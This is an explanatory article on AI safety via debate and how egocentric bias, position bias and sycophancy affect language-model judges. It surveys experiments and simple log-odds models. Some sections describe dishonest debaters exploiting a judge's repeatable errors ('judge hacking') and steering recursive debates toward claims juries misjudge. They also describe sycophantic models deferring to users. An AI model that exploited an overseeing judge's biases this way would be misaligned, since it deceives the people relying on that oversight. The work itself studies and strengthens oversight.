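# Egocentric bias, position bias and sycophancy in language models that judge or argue debates

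## Debate, its judge and the three biases

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot settle alone. Two debaters, usually language models, argue for opposing answers. A judge who does not know the answer reads the exchange and chooses between the two answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which studies how people or models can accurately supervise systems more capable than they are.

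Language models now do much of the judging, and three biases can decide their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the truth. Egocentric bias is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer or speaker because of its place in the order. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a view because somebody holds it, whether or not the evidence supports it.

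### Why debate

Most chat models are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

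Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point them out. But an alleged flaw may not be real, in which case somebody has to point that out too, and the exchange becomes a debate if it continues long enough.

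The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that cares only about winning should still tell the truth, because a capable opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They called the claim empirical, to be tested in each setting.

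They also used an analogy with complexity theory to argue that a weak judge could in principle supervise far stronger debaters. Let H be a judge that can check a statement *q* quickly, meaning in polynomial time. A judge working alone computes H(*q*), which covers the class of problems called P. If one adviser may supply a supporting argument *x*, the question becomes whether ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), which covers the larger class NP. If an opponent then picks the most damaging reply *y*, the first debater wins only if ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), that is, if some opening argument survives every possible reply. If the two alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which contains P and NP and includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

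The analogy assumes perfect play, which can require the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. The analogy also assumes that H, the judge in the formulas, gets the last small step right every time, which no human or language model does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

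### One debate, from question to verdict

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice, one debater, answers Alaska, and Bob, the other, answers Bali. The judge would side with Bob at this point because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

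All the possible arguments and counterarguments about the two places form a tree far too large to show anybody, so the debate follows a single path through it. The assumption is that two strong opponents will steer towards the point that decides the matter. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, since Bali was enough to beat her original answer. The judge can change their mind along the way without harm, as long as the changes stop. Irving and colleagues say the method isn't working if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate.

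Recent experiments are more rigid than the 2018 game, in which the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters now usually offer two answers, one right and one wrong, and assign a side to each debater. They also have to arrange for the judge not to know the answer. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story but kept it from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known culprits and gave each side three speeches, one to set the scene, one to accuse its assigned suspect and one to rebut.

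Under the scoring that Michael and colleagues used, a debater scores log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. The judge scores log₂(*p*\*) − 0.05*t*, where *p*\* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Only the judge's score depends on which answer is correct. Debaters therefore have an incentive to use any argument that persuades the judge, sound or unsound, and if the judge has a predictable bias, they can raise their scores by using it to mislead the judge.

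### Consultancy, opponents and the order of speaking

Researchers test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before accepting or rejecting that answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes the set-up a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert adviser may be lying and nobody is there to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

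Consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time lowers the judge's accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. To measure how much each protocol amplifies the stronger model's existing mistakes, they also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, and open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given and the other argues against it. As a simpler control, they had the judge answer the question without help.

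A debate can be self-play, between two copies of one model, or cross-play, between different models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used cross-play tournaments to rank debaters by persuasiveness and self-play to measure how often the judge found the right answer. In cross-play, a judge's preference for one model's text can give that side an edge, most obviously through egocentric bias when the judge is the same model as one of the debaters. This preference gives neither side an edge in self-play, because the same model wrote both speeches.

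Debaters can speak simultaneously, each writing its speech for the round without seeing the opponent's, or sequentially, so that the second speaker can answer the first. In a research update from autumn 2023, Anthropic wrote that sequential turns make debate a game of perfect information, like chess, while simultaneous turns make it one of imperfect information. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating speeches.

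Irving and colleagues recognised from the start that speaking first or second might give a debater an advantage. They suggested simultaneous moves, two debates with the order reversed, or a handicap like the extra points that the second player receives in Go. Simultaneous moves do not eliminate the problem, because the judge still reads a transcript in which one speech has to come before the other. Khan and colleagues used simultaneous turns but still ran every model judgement twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

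### Why models sit in the judge's chair

The original proposal was for a human judge, but because human time is expensive, it suggested that trained models predict most of the verdicts. Cost is still the main reason for using models as judges. Khan and colleagues' experiments with human judges took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Kenton and colleagues used models in place of people, which allowed them to cover nine tasks with about five million model calls.

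Outside debate, developers had already begun using models to grade chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recommended the practice because it scales and because a model can write out reasons for its verdict. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) prompted model judges to imitate people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and compared them with human judges and with the same sort of model given no persona.

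Grading two chatbot answers is a narrower task than following an argument over several rounds, and a model that does the first well may not do the second well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates.

### What each bias looks like

Position bias is the easiest of the three to demonstrate. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna, a smaller open model. GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and better when it came first, but preferred Vicuna's when the order was reversed. This test is called an order swap, and the flip rate is the share of verdicts that switch to the other answer. A high flip rate is evidence of position bias only if the flips favour one position, because a judge that chose at random would also flip about half its verdicts.

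For egocentric bias, imagine a model that writes one of two equally good summaries and then, as judge, picks its own. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, defined the bias as "the inclination to prioritize one's own responses regardless of response quality". They took the word "egocentric" from psychology, citing work by Ross and Sicoly from 1979, and gave "self-preference" as an alternative. Zheng and colleagues borrowed a different psychological term, "self-enhancement bias", for the same effect. Later work has kept Koo's word; *FinGrAct* (2025), on automatic fact-checking, adopts it for evaluators that favour their own model's text. (Khan and colleagues also call a transcript "egocentric", but they only mean that it shows a debater its own arguments first.)

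The psychological definition that Koo and colleagues quote covers two things, a high opinion of oneself and a readiness to accept ideas that match one's own. For a judge of debates these come apart, and a further variant sits between them:

- **Own text.** The judge favours a speech that the same model wrote.
- **Text from related models.** The judge favours a speech by a sibling, say an earlier version of itself or a model that learned from its outputs.
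- **Own answer.** The judge favours whichever side defends its prior belief, the answer it would have given before reading the debate. Authorship has nothing to do with it.

Self-play separates a judge's preference for its own text from its preference for its own answer. When one model plays both debaters and the judge, the first preference cannot help either side, but the second can decide the whole debate. Irving and colleagues worried about the human version of the second, belief bias, in which people rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this bias by using fictional stories, and in 91% of debates the judge started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. Rahman and colleagues instead recruited people who held strong views on the subject.

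*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding the label "(You)" to one of two answers and checking whether the judge's choice changes. Unlike the tests above, this one measures a preference for text labelled as the judge's own. A judge with that preference may not favour its own text when it is unlabelled.

Suppose a user asks a model to judge the holiday debate and mentions that Alaska must be right. The model is sycophantic if it then changes its verdict to Alaska without any new argument for it. Michael and colleagues describe language models as "reinforcing the inferred opinions of their interlocutors", and *CogBias* (2026) groups such tendencies with biases that arise from training methods like RLHF. That origin would make sense, since annotators who reward agreement train the model to agree.

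A model can defer to a user, a debater or another model, with different consequences. If a judge defers to the user, the person who asked for the verdict partly dictates it. A judge that defers to a debater gives way because the debater insists, even though nothing the debater has said supports its insistence. A model that defers to another model drops its own answer because the other model gave a different one. Debaters can be sycophantic too. In the protocol that Michael and colleagues used, debaters see the judge's current probabilities after each round, which gives a sycophantic debater the information it needs to tailor its arguments to the judge's view.

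### Two kinds of "debate"

Deference to fellow models comes up mostly in research on a different procedure that is also called "debate". Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or vote. The literature often calls this multi-agent debate, but "multi-agent discussion" describes it better, because no model has to defend an assigned side and there is usually no separate judge. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since discussion aims to improve the models' answers, in mathematics or translation for example, while oversight debate aims to let a weak judge supervise strong debaters.

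Evidence about models in discussions should be applied with care to debaters with assigned sides, and vice versa. A model that gives in to its peers in a discussion was free to keep its answer, whereas a debater with an assigned side is instructed to defend it, so the cause may be different if it concedes.

### When a preference is a bias

Egocentric bias is a judge's preference for its own answer when both answers are equally good. It can be written as P(judge picks its own answer | equal quality) − ½, which is zero for a judge without this bias, however often it picks its own answer overall. The overall win rate alone doesn't measure the bias. Suppose a judge prefers its own answer in 70 pairs out of 100. A perfect judge would have given the same verdicts if its answer really was better in those 70, but if all the pairs were evenly matched, the judge has a large bias.

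Koo and colleagues acknowledged that a strong model compared with weak ones will often be right to prefer itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a higher win rate than human judges did, but the model judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so they declined to conclude that the bias existed. They noted that a controlled test is hard to build because one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

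Some biases are easier to control for. *CogBias* presents every item in two versions, with and without the suspected trigger, so that any difference must come from the trigger. Swapping the order of two finished answers does this for position bias, and adding or removing a user's opinion does it for sycophancy. The order swap doesn't work for sequential debates, because exchanging the speeches would put a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts. A second speaker who wins more often may also simply have made better use of the chance to reply, in which case the format favors that speaker and the judge may be judging correctly.

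Deference is not always a bias either. An informed user's opinion is evidence, and a sensible judge gives it some weight. But when an experimenter has assigned the sides, a debater's stated position is not evidence, because each debater will assert its answer whether it is true or false. The judge can learn only from the arguments and quotations. A judge who knows something about the subject should use that knowledge, but becomes biased when it gives a sound argument less weight because the conclusion is unwelcome.

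## Theory: how a biased judge changes who wins

How much a bias matters depends on how close the debate would have been without it. A small formula makes this precise, but it is only an illustration, and any numbers without a named source are made up.

Let *p* be the probability that the judge sides with the honest debater, who defends the correct answer. The log-odds of a correct verdict are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88%, and negative values mean that the honest side usually loses. Let *m* be the merit of the honest side's case and *b* the strength of the judge's bias. The log-odds are *m* + *b* when the bias helps the honest side and *m* − *b* when it hurts. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

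### Position bias: a small loss and a large gap

Take a judge that favours whoever comes first, and a debate with *m* = 1. An unbiased judge would be right 73% of the time. With *b* = 1, the judge is right σ(2) = 88% of the time when the honest speech comes first, and σ(0) = 50% when it comes second. If the experimenters randomise the order, accuracy averages

½[σ(*m* + *b*) + σ(*m* − *b*)] = 69%.

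The bias has turned half the debates into coin tosses, and average accuracy has fallen by only four points. Anyone who reports only the average will miss the gap of 38 points between the two positions. With *m* kept at 1, other strengths of bias give:

| Bias *b* | Honest side in the favoured position | Honest side in the other position | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
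| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 20 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 38 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 68 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 86 |

When the bias is small, the gap grows in proportion to *b* but the loss of accuracy grows with *b*², so average accuracy is a poor way to look for position bias. The bias affects close debates most. At *m* = 3, a bias of 1 lowers average accuracy only from 95% to 93%. At *m* = 0, where neither side has the better case, the same bias makes the side that comes first win 73% of the time.

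Position bias can't make lying the better strategy if the order is random. In either position, the honest debater wins more often than a liar would, so its average win rate stays above 50% whenever *m* is above zero.

The formula also shows how to read a flip rate. If the judge's two verdicts in an order swap are independent draws, an unbiased judge with *m* = 1 changes its answer in 39% of swaps from noise alone, and a bias of 1 raises this only to 50%. The unbiased judge's flips favour each position equally often, but 44 of the biased judge's 50 flips per hundred swaps favour the first speaker.

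*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for models that compare pairs of answers. Cai, Fan and colleagues point out that averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders doesn't remove the bias. In the example above, that average is 69%, while the unbiased figure is 73%. Averaging the log-odds gives the unbiased figure, since (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and σ(1) = 73%. Half the difference between the log-odds gives *b*.

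The bias can be measured even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and prefers the first answer each time. No ranking of the three answers fits those preferences, and adding the three log-odds cancels the answers' merits and leaves 3*b*. This method could be useful with human judges, who can't read a debate a second time as if it were new.

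Signal detection theory in psychology similarly separates how well an observer tells two cases apart from how inclined the observer is to give one particular answer. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges of debates this way.

Sequential debates need one more term, *r*, for the real advantage of being able to reply. Rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed measures the combined effect of *r* and *b* but can't separate them.

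### Which biases cancel in which format

A judge that prefers its own text adds a bonus *b* to every speech its model wrote, so in self-play the bonus cancels and accuracy returns to σ(*m*). *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a related symmetry. A model debating a copy of itself has exactly a 50% chance of winning, so if both debaters expect better odds, they must be overconfident.

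In cross-play, suppose that the judge is the same model as one of two equally good debaters, each debater defends the correct answer half the time, and *m* and *b* are both 1. The judge's own model then wins 88% of the debates in which it is honest and 50% of those in which it is dishonest, or 69% overall. A tournament table would rank it well above the other debater, even though they are equally good. Swapping the order of the speeches doesn't help, because it doesn't change which model wrote them. Having each model argue both sides balances the accuracy figures but leaves the ranking wrong. A judge from another model family would avoid the problem, provided it has no preference for either debater's text.

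The judge may instead lean towards an answer, either because of its own prior belief or because a user has stated a view. That bias survives self-play and order swaps alike, and its effect depends on *q*, the share of questions on which the favoured answer is correct:

accuracy = *q*σ(*m* + *b*) + (1 − *q*)σ(*m* − *b*).

For a sycophantic judge with *m* = 1 and *b* = 1, and a user who is right 30% of the time, accuracy is 0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 50% = 61%. The order of the two sides doesn't change this result. If the pull *b* rises to 2, accuracy drops to 47%, so the dishonest side wins more than half the time, which random position bias cannot cause.

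Following the user can also help. With the same *m* and *b*, the sycophantic judge does better than the unbiased one when the user is right on more than about 60% of questions. If the user's opinion is independent of the arguments, Bayes' rule gives it a weight of log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A weight of 1 is correct for a user who is right 73% of the time. For a user who is right 30% of the time, the correct weight is −0.85, so the judge should count the opinion as evidence against the answer the user favors.

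In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, then had it judge real debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Average accuracy barely changed, from 52% before the debate to 51% after it. But the 51% combines judges with the true belief, who ended at 93%, and judges with the false belief, who ended at 8%.

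With those figures, the formula gives a merit of about 0.1 and a pull of about 2.5. The pull was about 2.1 before the debate, so reading the arguments seems to have strengthened the belief slightly. Some of this may come from the judges following their prompt, which included instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons.

A judge's deference to insistent debaters cancels out when both insist equally, but not in consultancy, where nobody contradicts the consultant. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge with *m* = 1 and *b* = 1 is right 69% of the time, compared with 73% in a debate. So debate could beat consultancy even if the second debater contributed nothing except equal insistence.

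| The judge's bias | Self-play | Cross-play | Order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Remains | Remains | Reveals the bias and balances it between the sides, but doesn't restore full accuracy |
| Own text | Cancels | Favours the judge's own model | No effect |
| Own answer | Remains | Remains | No effect |
| User's stated view | Remains | Remains | No effect |
| Deference to an insistent debater | Cancels if both copies insist equally | Favours the more insistent model | No effect |

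### Random errors and repeatable ones

Even an unbiased judge with *m* = 1 is wrong 27% of the time. If those errors are random, taking the majority of repeated verdicts removes most of them. The majority of three independent verdicts is right 82% of the time, and the majority of nine 93%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic error in human judges as a separate problem from noise, which enough samples will overcome. With a bias of 2 against the honest side, repetition makes the result worse. A single verdict is right 27% of the time, and the majority of nine only 7%.

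A debater with a weak case can still exploit noise. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable, as losing players do in Go. But confusion can only shrink *m* towards zero, so accuracy falls towards 50% but not below it. A bias larger than *m* against the honest side reduces its chance of winning to below 50%, and a debater that only wants to win should then lie.

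*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring this incentive with the agent score difference, which is how much more a protocol rewards truth-telling than deception. If each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to their side, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, the difference between the two scores in a single debate equals the log-odds, *m* + *b* or *m* − *b* (in the base used for scoring).

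A debater can plan to exploit a judge's error only if the error recurs on the same input, because the debater can then learn that a certain appeal always works. The 2019 paper compares this to finding a "bug" in the judge. Human debaters can exploit judges' errors too. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, where the debaters were people, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's in 29% of the judges' mistakes in debates. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 63% of the human judges who didn't decide by inconsistencies in the stories chose the debater whose speeches exploited a cognitive bias. If the sides were otherwise evenly matched, that corresponds to a *b* of about 0.5.

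Both debaters can often exploit the same bias in a judge. If long speeches impress the judge, both can write long speeches, and the bias cancels out. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a result consistent with this. With a judge that didn't adapt, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. Biases that only one debater can exploit are more worrying. For example, a popular misconception helps the debater who defends it, and the honest opponent has no equally strong misconception to appeal to.

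### Judge hacking and the case for juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call exploiting a judge's errors "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. This challenges an assumption of debate theory, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to lead to correctly rewarded behaviour.

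In recursive debate, a judge who rarely errs can still often pick the wrong winner. The debaters break a large claim into smaller ones, dispute one of those, and repeat until the judge has to decide only one small claim. Suppose the judge is systematically wrong about 1% of such claims. If the final claim were chosen at random, the judge would go wrong in 1% of debates. But suppose a dishonest debater knows where the judge errs and can steer the debate to any of 100 final claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge makes a mistake the debater can use on at least one of those claims is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

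This argument holds only if the judge's errors are stable, the dishonest debater can predict and steer towards them, and the honest debater can neither prevent this nor talk the judge out of the mistake. Many models tend to repeat their verdicts, so stability is easy to assume for them, but the debater's ability to steer depends on the protocol. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If that includes the debaters, the 63% is too high, though they would gradually learn where the errors are by training against the same judge.

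The case for a jury goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, gives its conditions for a question with two possible answers. If the reviewers judge independently and each is right at least half the time, adding reviewers raises the group's accuracy. If everyone's accuracy is known, the best way to weight the votes is by the log-odds of each reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who is right 88% of the time then counts twice as much as one who is right 73% of the time.

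In the recursive example, a jury looks very effective. If three judges are each wrong about 1% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about only 0.03% of claims. The chance that a debater can reach a misjudged claim among 100 then falls from 63% to about 3%.

### When the jurors share a bias

If all three judges are wrong about the same 1% of claims, the chance stays at 63%. If they share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the chance is still about 40%. A majority vote removes only the errors that one judge makes alone, so a debater who knows the jury will look for errors that the judges share.

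When jurors share a strong bias, adding more of them can reduce average accuracy. For example, a single juror with *m* = 1 who favours the first speaker with *b* = 2 is right 61% of the time, averaged over both orders. A majority of nine such jurors is almost always right when the honest side speaks first but only 7% of the time when it speaks second, which averages 53%. If five of the nine instead favour one position and four favour the other, all as strongly as before, the majority averages 82%.

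A shared bias also makes agreement among jurors weaker evidence that they are right. The odds that they are right are about 8,100 to 1 when nine independent, unbiased jurors with *m* = 1 agree, but only 11 to 1 when nine jurors who share the bias all choose the first speaker.

The argument for juries therefore depends on judges making different mistakes, and so far the evidence on language models is discouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors reduce a panel of nine models to about two independent votes. By the usual formula, *n* votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine votes are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.3. The best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) also shared most of their mistakes. Choosing different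 models doesn't guarantee independent errors, since the models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

A shared bias is easier to correct for if its direction and size are known. For the nine jurors above, the best rule is to accept the first speaker's answer only if at least eight vote for it, which raises average accuracy from 53% to 84%. Courts have used unequal thresholds for other reasons. *When consensus acquits* describes the procedure of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which needed a bare majority to acquit but a majority of two to convict. In a debate, the experimenters at least know the direction of the bias when it comes from a user's stated view, but they may not know that all their judges believe the same falsehood.

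Weighting votes by confidence is another option, which the UK AI Security Institute lists among its research questions. It works if mistaken jurors are less confident than correct ones, but a shared misconception may make the mistaken jurors confident too.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, majority voting among copies of one model preserved a false belief that the copies shared, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted. The debaters in these experiments had to defend fixed statements, so they couldn't search for claims that a jury would get wrong. A jury that performs well on fixed statements could still fail against debaters who can steer the dispute toward such claims.

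## Order-swap experiments: position bias in model judges

In an order swap, the judge compares two finished answers to one question, X and Y, once with X first and once, starting afresh, with Y first. The pair of verdicts can come out in four ways:

| Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Second answer | Consistent, X wins twice |
| Second answer | First answer | Consistent, Y wins twice |
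| First answer | First answer | Always first (primacy) |
| Second answer | Second answer | Always second (recency) |

If the judge may call a tie, a tie in both orders counts as consistent. A tie in one order and a win for the answer shown first in the other suggests a weaker preference for the first position. Some experimenters count this as primacy bias and others exclude it, so their totals aren't always comparable.

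If a judge sees two answers in only one order and picks the first, X, then X may be better or the judge may be biased toward the first position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that more data from the same order can't distinguish these explanations, because adding any amount to X's merit and subtracting the same amount from the position bias leaves the judge's odds of picking X unchanged.

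A verdict can also change by chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random. Repeating the same order as well shows how often this happens. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this with four small open models on 100 pairs of answers, with random sampling turned off. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating it changed none, as expected without sampling, so chance can't explain the flips. Turning sampling off doesn't always prevent chance changes, though. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) reran 11 judges on identical prompts in *Safer or Luckier?*, three still showed changes of 3.1% to 5.7%.

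### Position consistency and preference fairness

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) is the largest study devoted to this bias. It covers over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. Each judge compared answers from many models with a fixed baseline answer, written by Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench and by a human for DevBench.

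Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. With two answers and no ties, it is simply one minus the flip rate. It gives no hint of direction, which is why Shi and colleagues added preference fairness. Let *p* be the number of always-first pairs and *r* the number of always-second pairs. The raw score is

*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*),

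rescaled to run from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second. The formula is simpler than it looks. Since *r*² − *p*² = (*r* − *p*)(*r* + *p*), the raw score is just *r* − *p*, and with *n* pairs the rescaled score is (*r* − *p*)/*n*.

Suppose judges A and B are each consistent on 70 pairs out of 100, giving both a position consistency of 0.70. If judge A's other 30 pairs split evenly between the first and second positions, its preference fairness is 0. If judge B favours the first position in 24 and the second in 6, its preference fairness is −0.18. Only judge B would systematically favour one side across a set of debates.

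Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use a related measure: how far the share of all verdicts favoring the option shown first is from one half. Ignoring ties, this equals half the absolute value of preference fairness. It can be near zero even when many verdicts flip after a swap, if the flips toward the first and second positions roughly balance.

### Close answers and other predictors of a flip

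Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression to test which features of the judge, the answers and the task predicted position bias. The gap in quality between the two answers had a strong effect, and judges reversed their verdicts more often after a swap when the answers were close. Text length had very little effect. The same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. Judges with similar overall consistency also disagreed about individual pairs, and those pairs were the most prone to position bias.

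The quality-gap result is partly an artifact of how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They used the judges' own verdicts to calculate each answer-writing model's win rate, and took its distance from 50% as the quality gap. They counted every inconsistent pair as half a win, which limits how large the gap can be, whatever the real difference in quality. If 40% of a model's pairs are inconsistent, its win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points.

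Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They controlled the quality gap between answers by choosing which models wrote them. For an easy set, six models of very different ability each answered 650 questions. For a hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to every question. Twenty researchers who judged a sample took 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard one, which supports the view that the hard set's answers are more closely matched. Every model judge did worse on the hard set, with about three times as much inconsistency. This measure includes contradictions among several answers as well as order flips, but it avoids the circularity of the earlier evidence.

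The log-odds formula predicts this pattern for any constant bias towards one position, so an order swap on clearly unequal answers can miss the bias altogether. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports this limitation in its own check, which compared answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model.

How close two texts are stops mattering for most judges once they can see that the texts are the same. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave older models pairs of identical texts to judge and allowed ties. Most showed little or no position bias, but Llama 3 8B favoured the first copy by a net 64 points and Command R favoured the second by 36. When the two texts differed, changing the order of the answers changed a model's win rate by at least 4 points with nine of the 11 judges. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the change was 29 points in favour of the second text. With Command R, the win rate didn't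 change, despite that judge's bias on identical texts.

### How biased recent judges are

Feng and colleagues also measured how often a judge gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of a pair was swapped. Across 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2%, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The researchers call this positional bias, but the measure also counts random changes and cases where a judge declares a tie in one order and a win in the other. A judge that ignored the order and made independent random errors would be inconsistent at most 67% of the time, which is the rate for choosing blindly among the three possible verdicts. Llama's 76.2% must therefore come at least partly from the order, but the other two figures could include a good deal of noise.

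Small judges still flip often when noise is excluded. Shaik and colleagues tested four on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and found flip rates from 31.5% for Qwen3-4B to 50.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. On MT-Bench, the same judges flipped on 17% to 38% of pairs. JudgeBench verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right only 60% to 69% of the time.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026, including models released as late as that March. On their scale, a score of 0.5 would mean that the judge always chose the same position. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. For every 100 pairs shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B chose its favored position both times in about 38 more pairs than it chose the other position both times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning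 models are less biased, but there are large exceptions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, nearly double the 0.045 of GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

A model with a low position-bias score can still give unstable verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest score of the 21 models, yet Feng and colleagues found that it failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Conversely, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfectly consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but they had the two largest position biases in the study.

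The most lopsided result for a recent judge is in *BayesJudge*. Zhang and colleagues took news summaries from SummEval, a collection in which 16 systems summarise the same 100 articles, and paired them up. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, with random sampling turned off. The verdicts that depended on the order were:

| Judge | Always first | Always second | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
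| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |

The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If the three-judge comparison used the same pairs, swapping the order changed Haiku's verdict on 91% of them, GPT-4o-mini's on 33% and DeepSeek's on 14%. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek effectively indifferent to position. That seems slightly overstated, since a judge with no position bias would rarely split 106 pairs as unevenly as 68 to 38.

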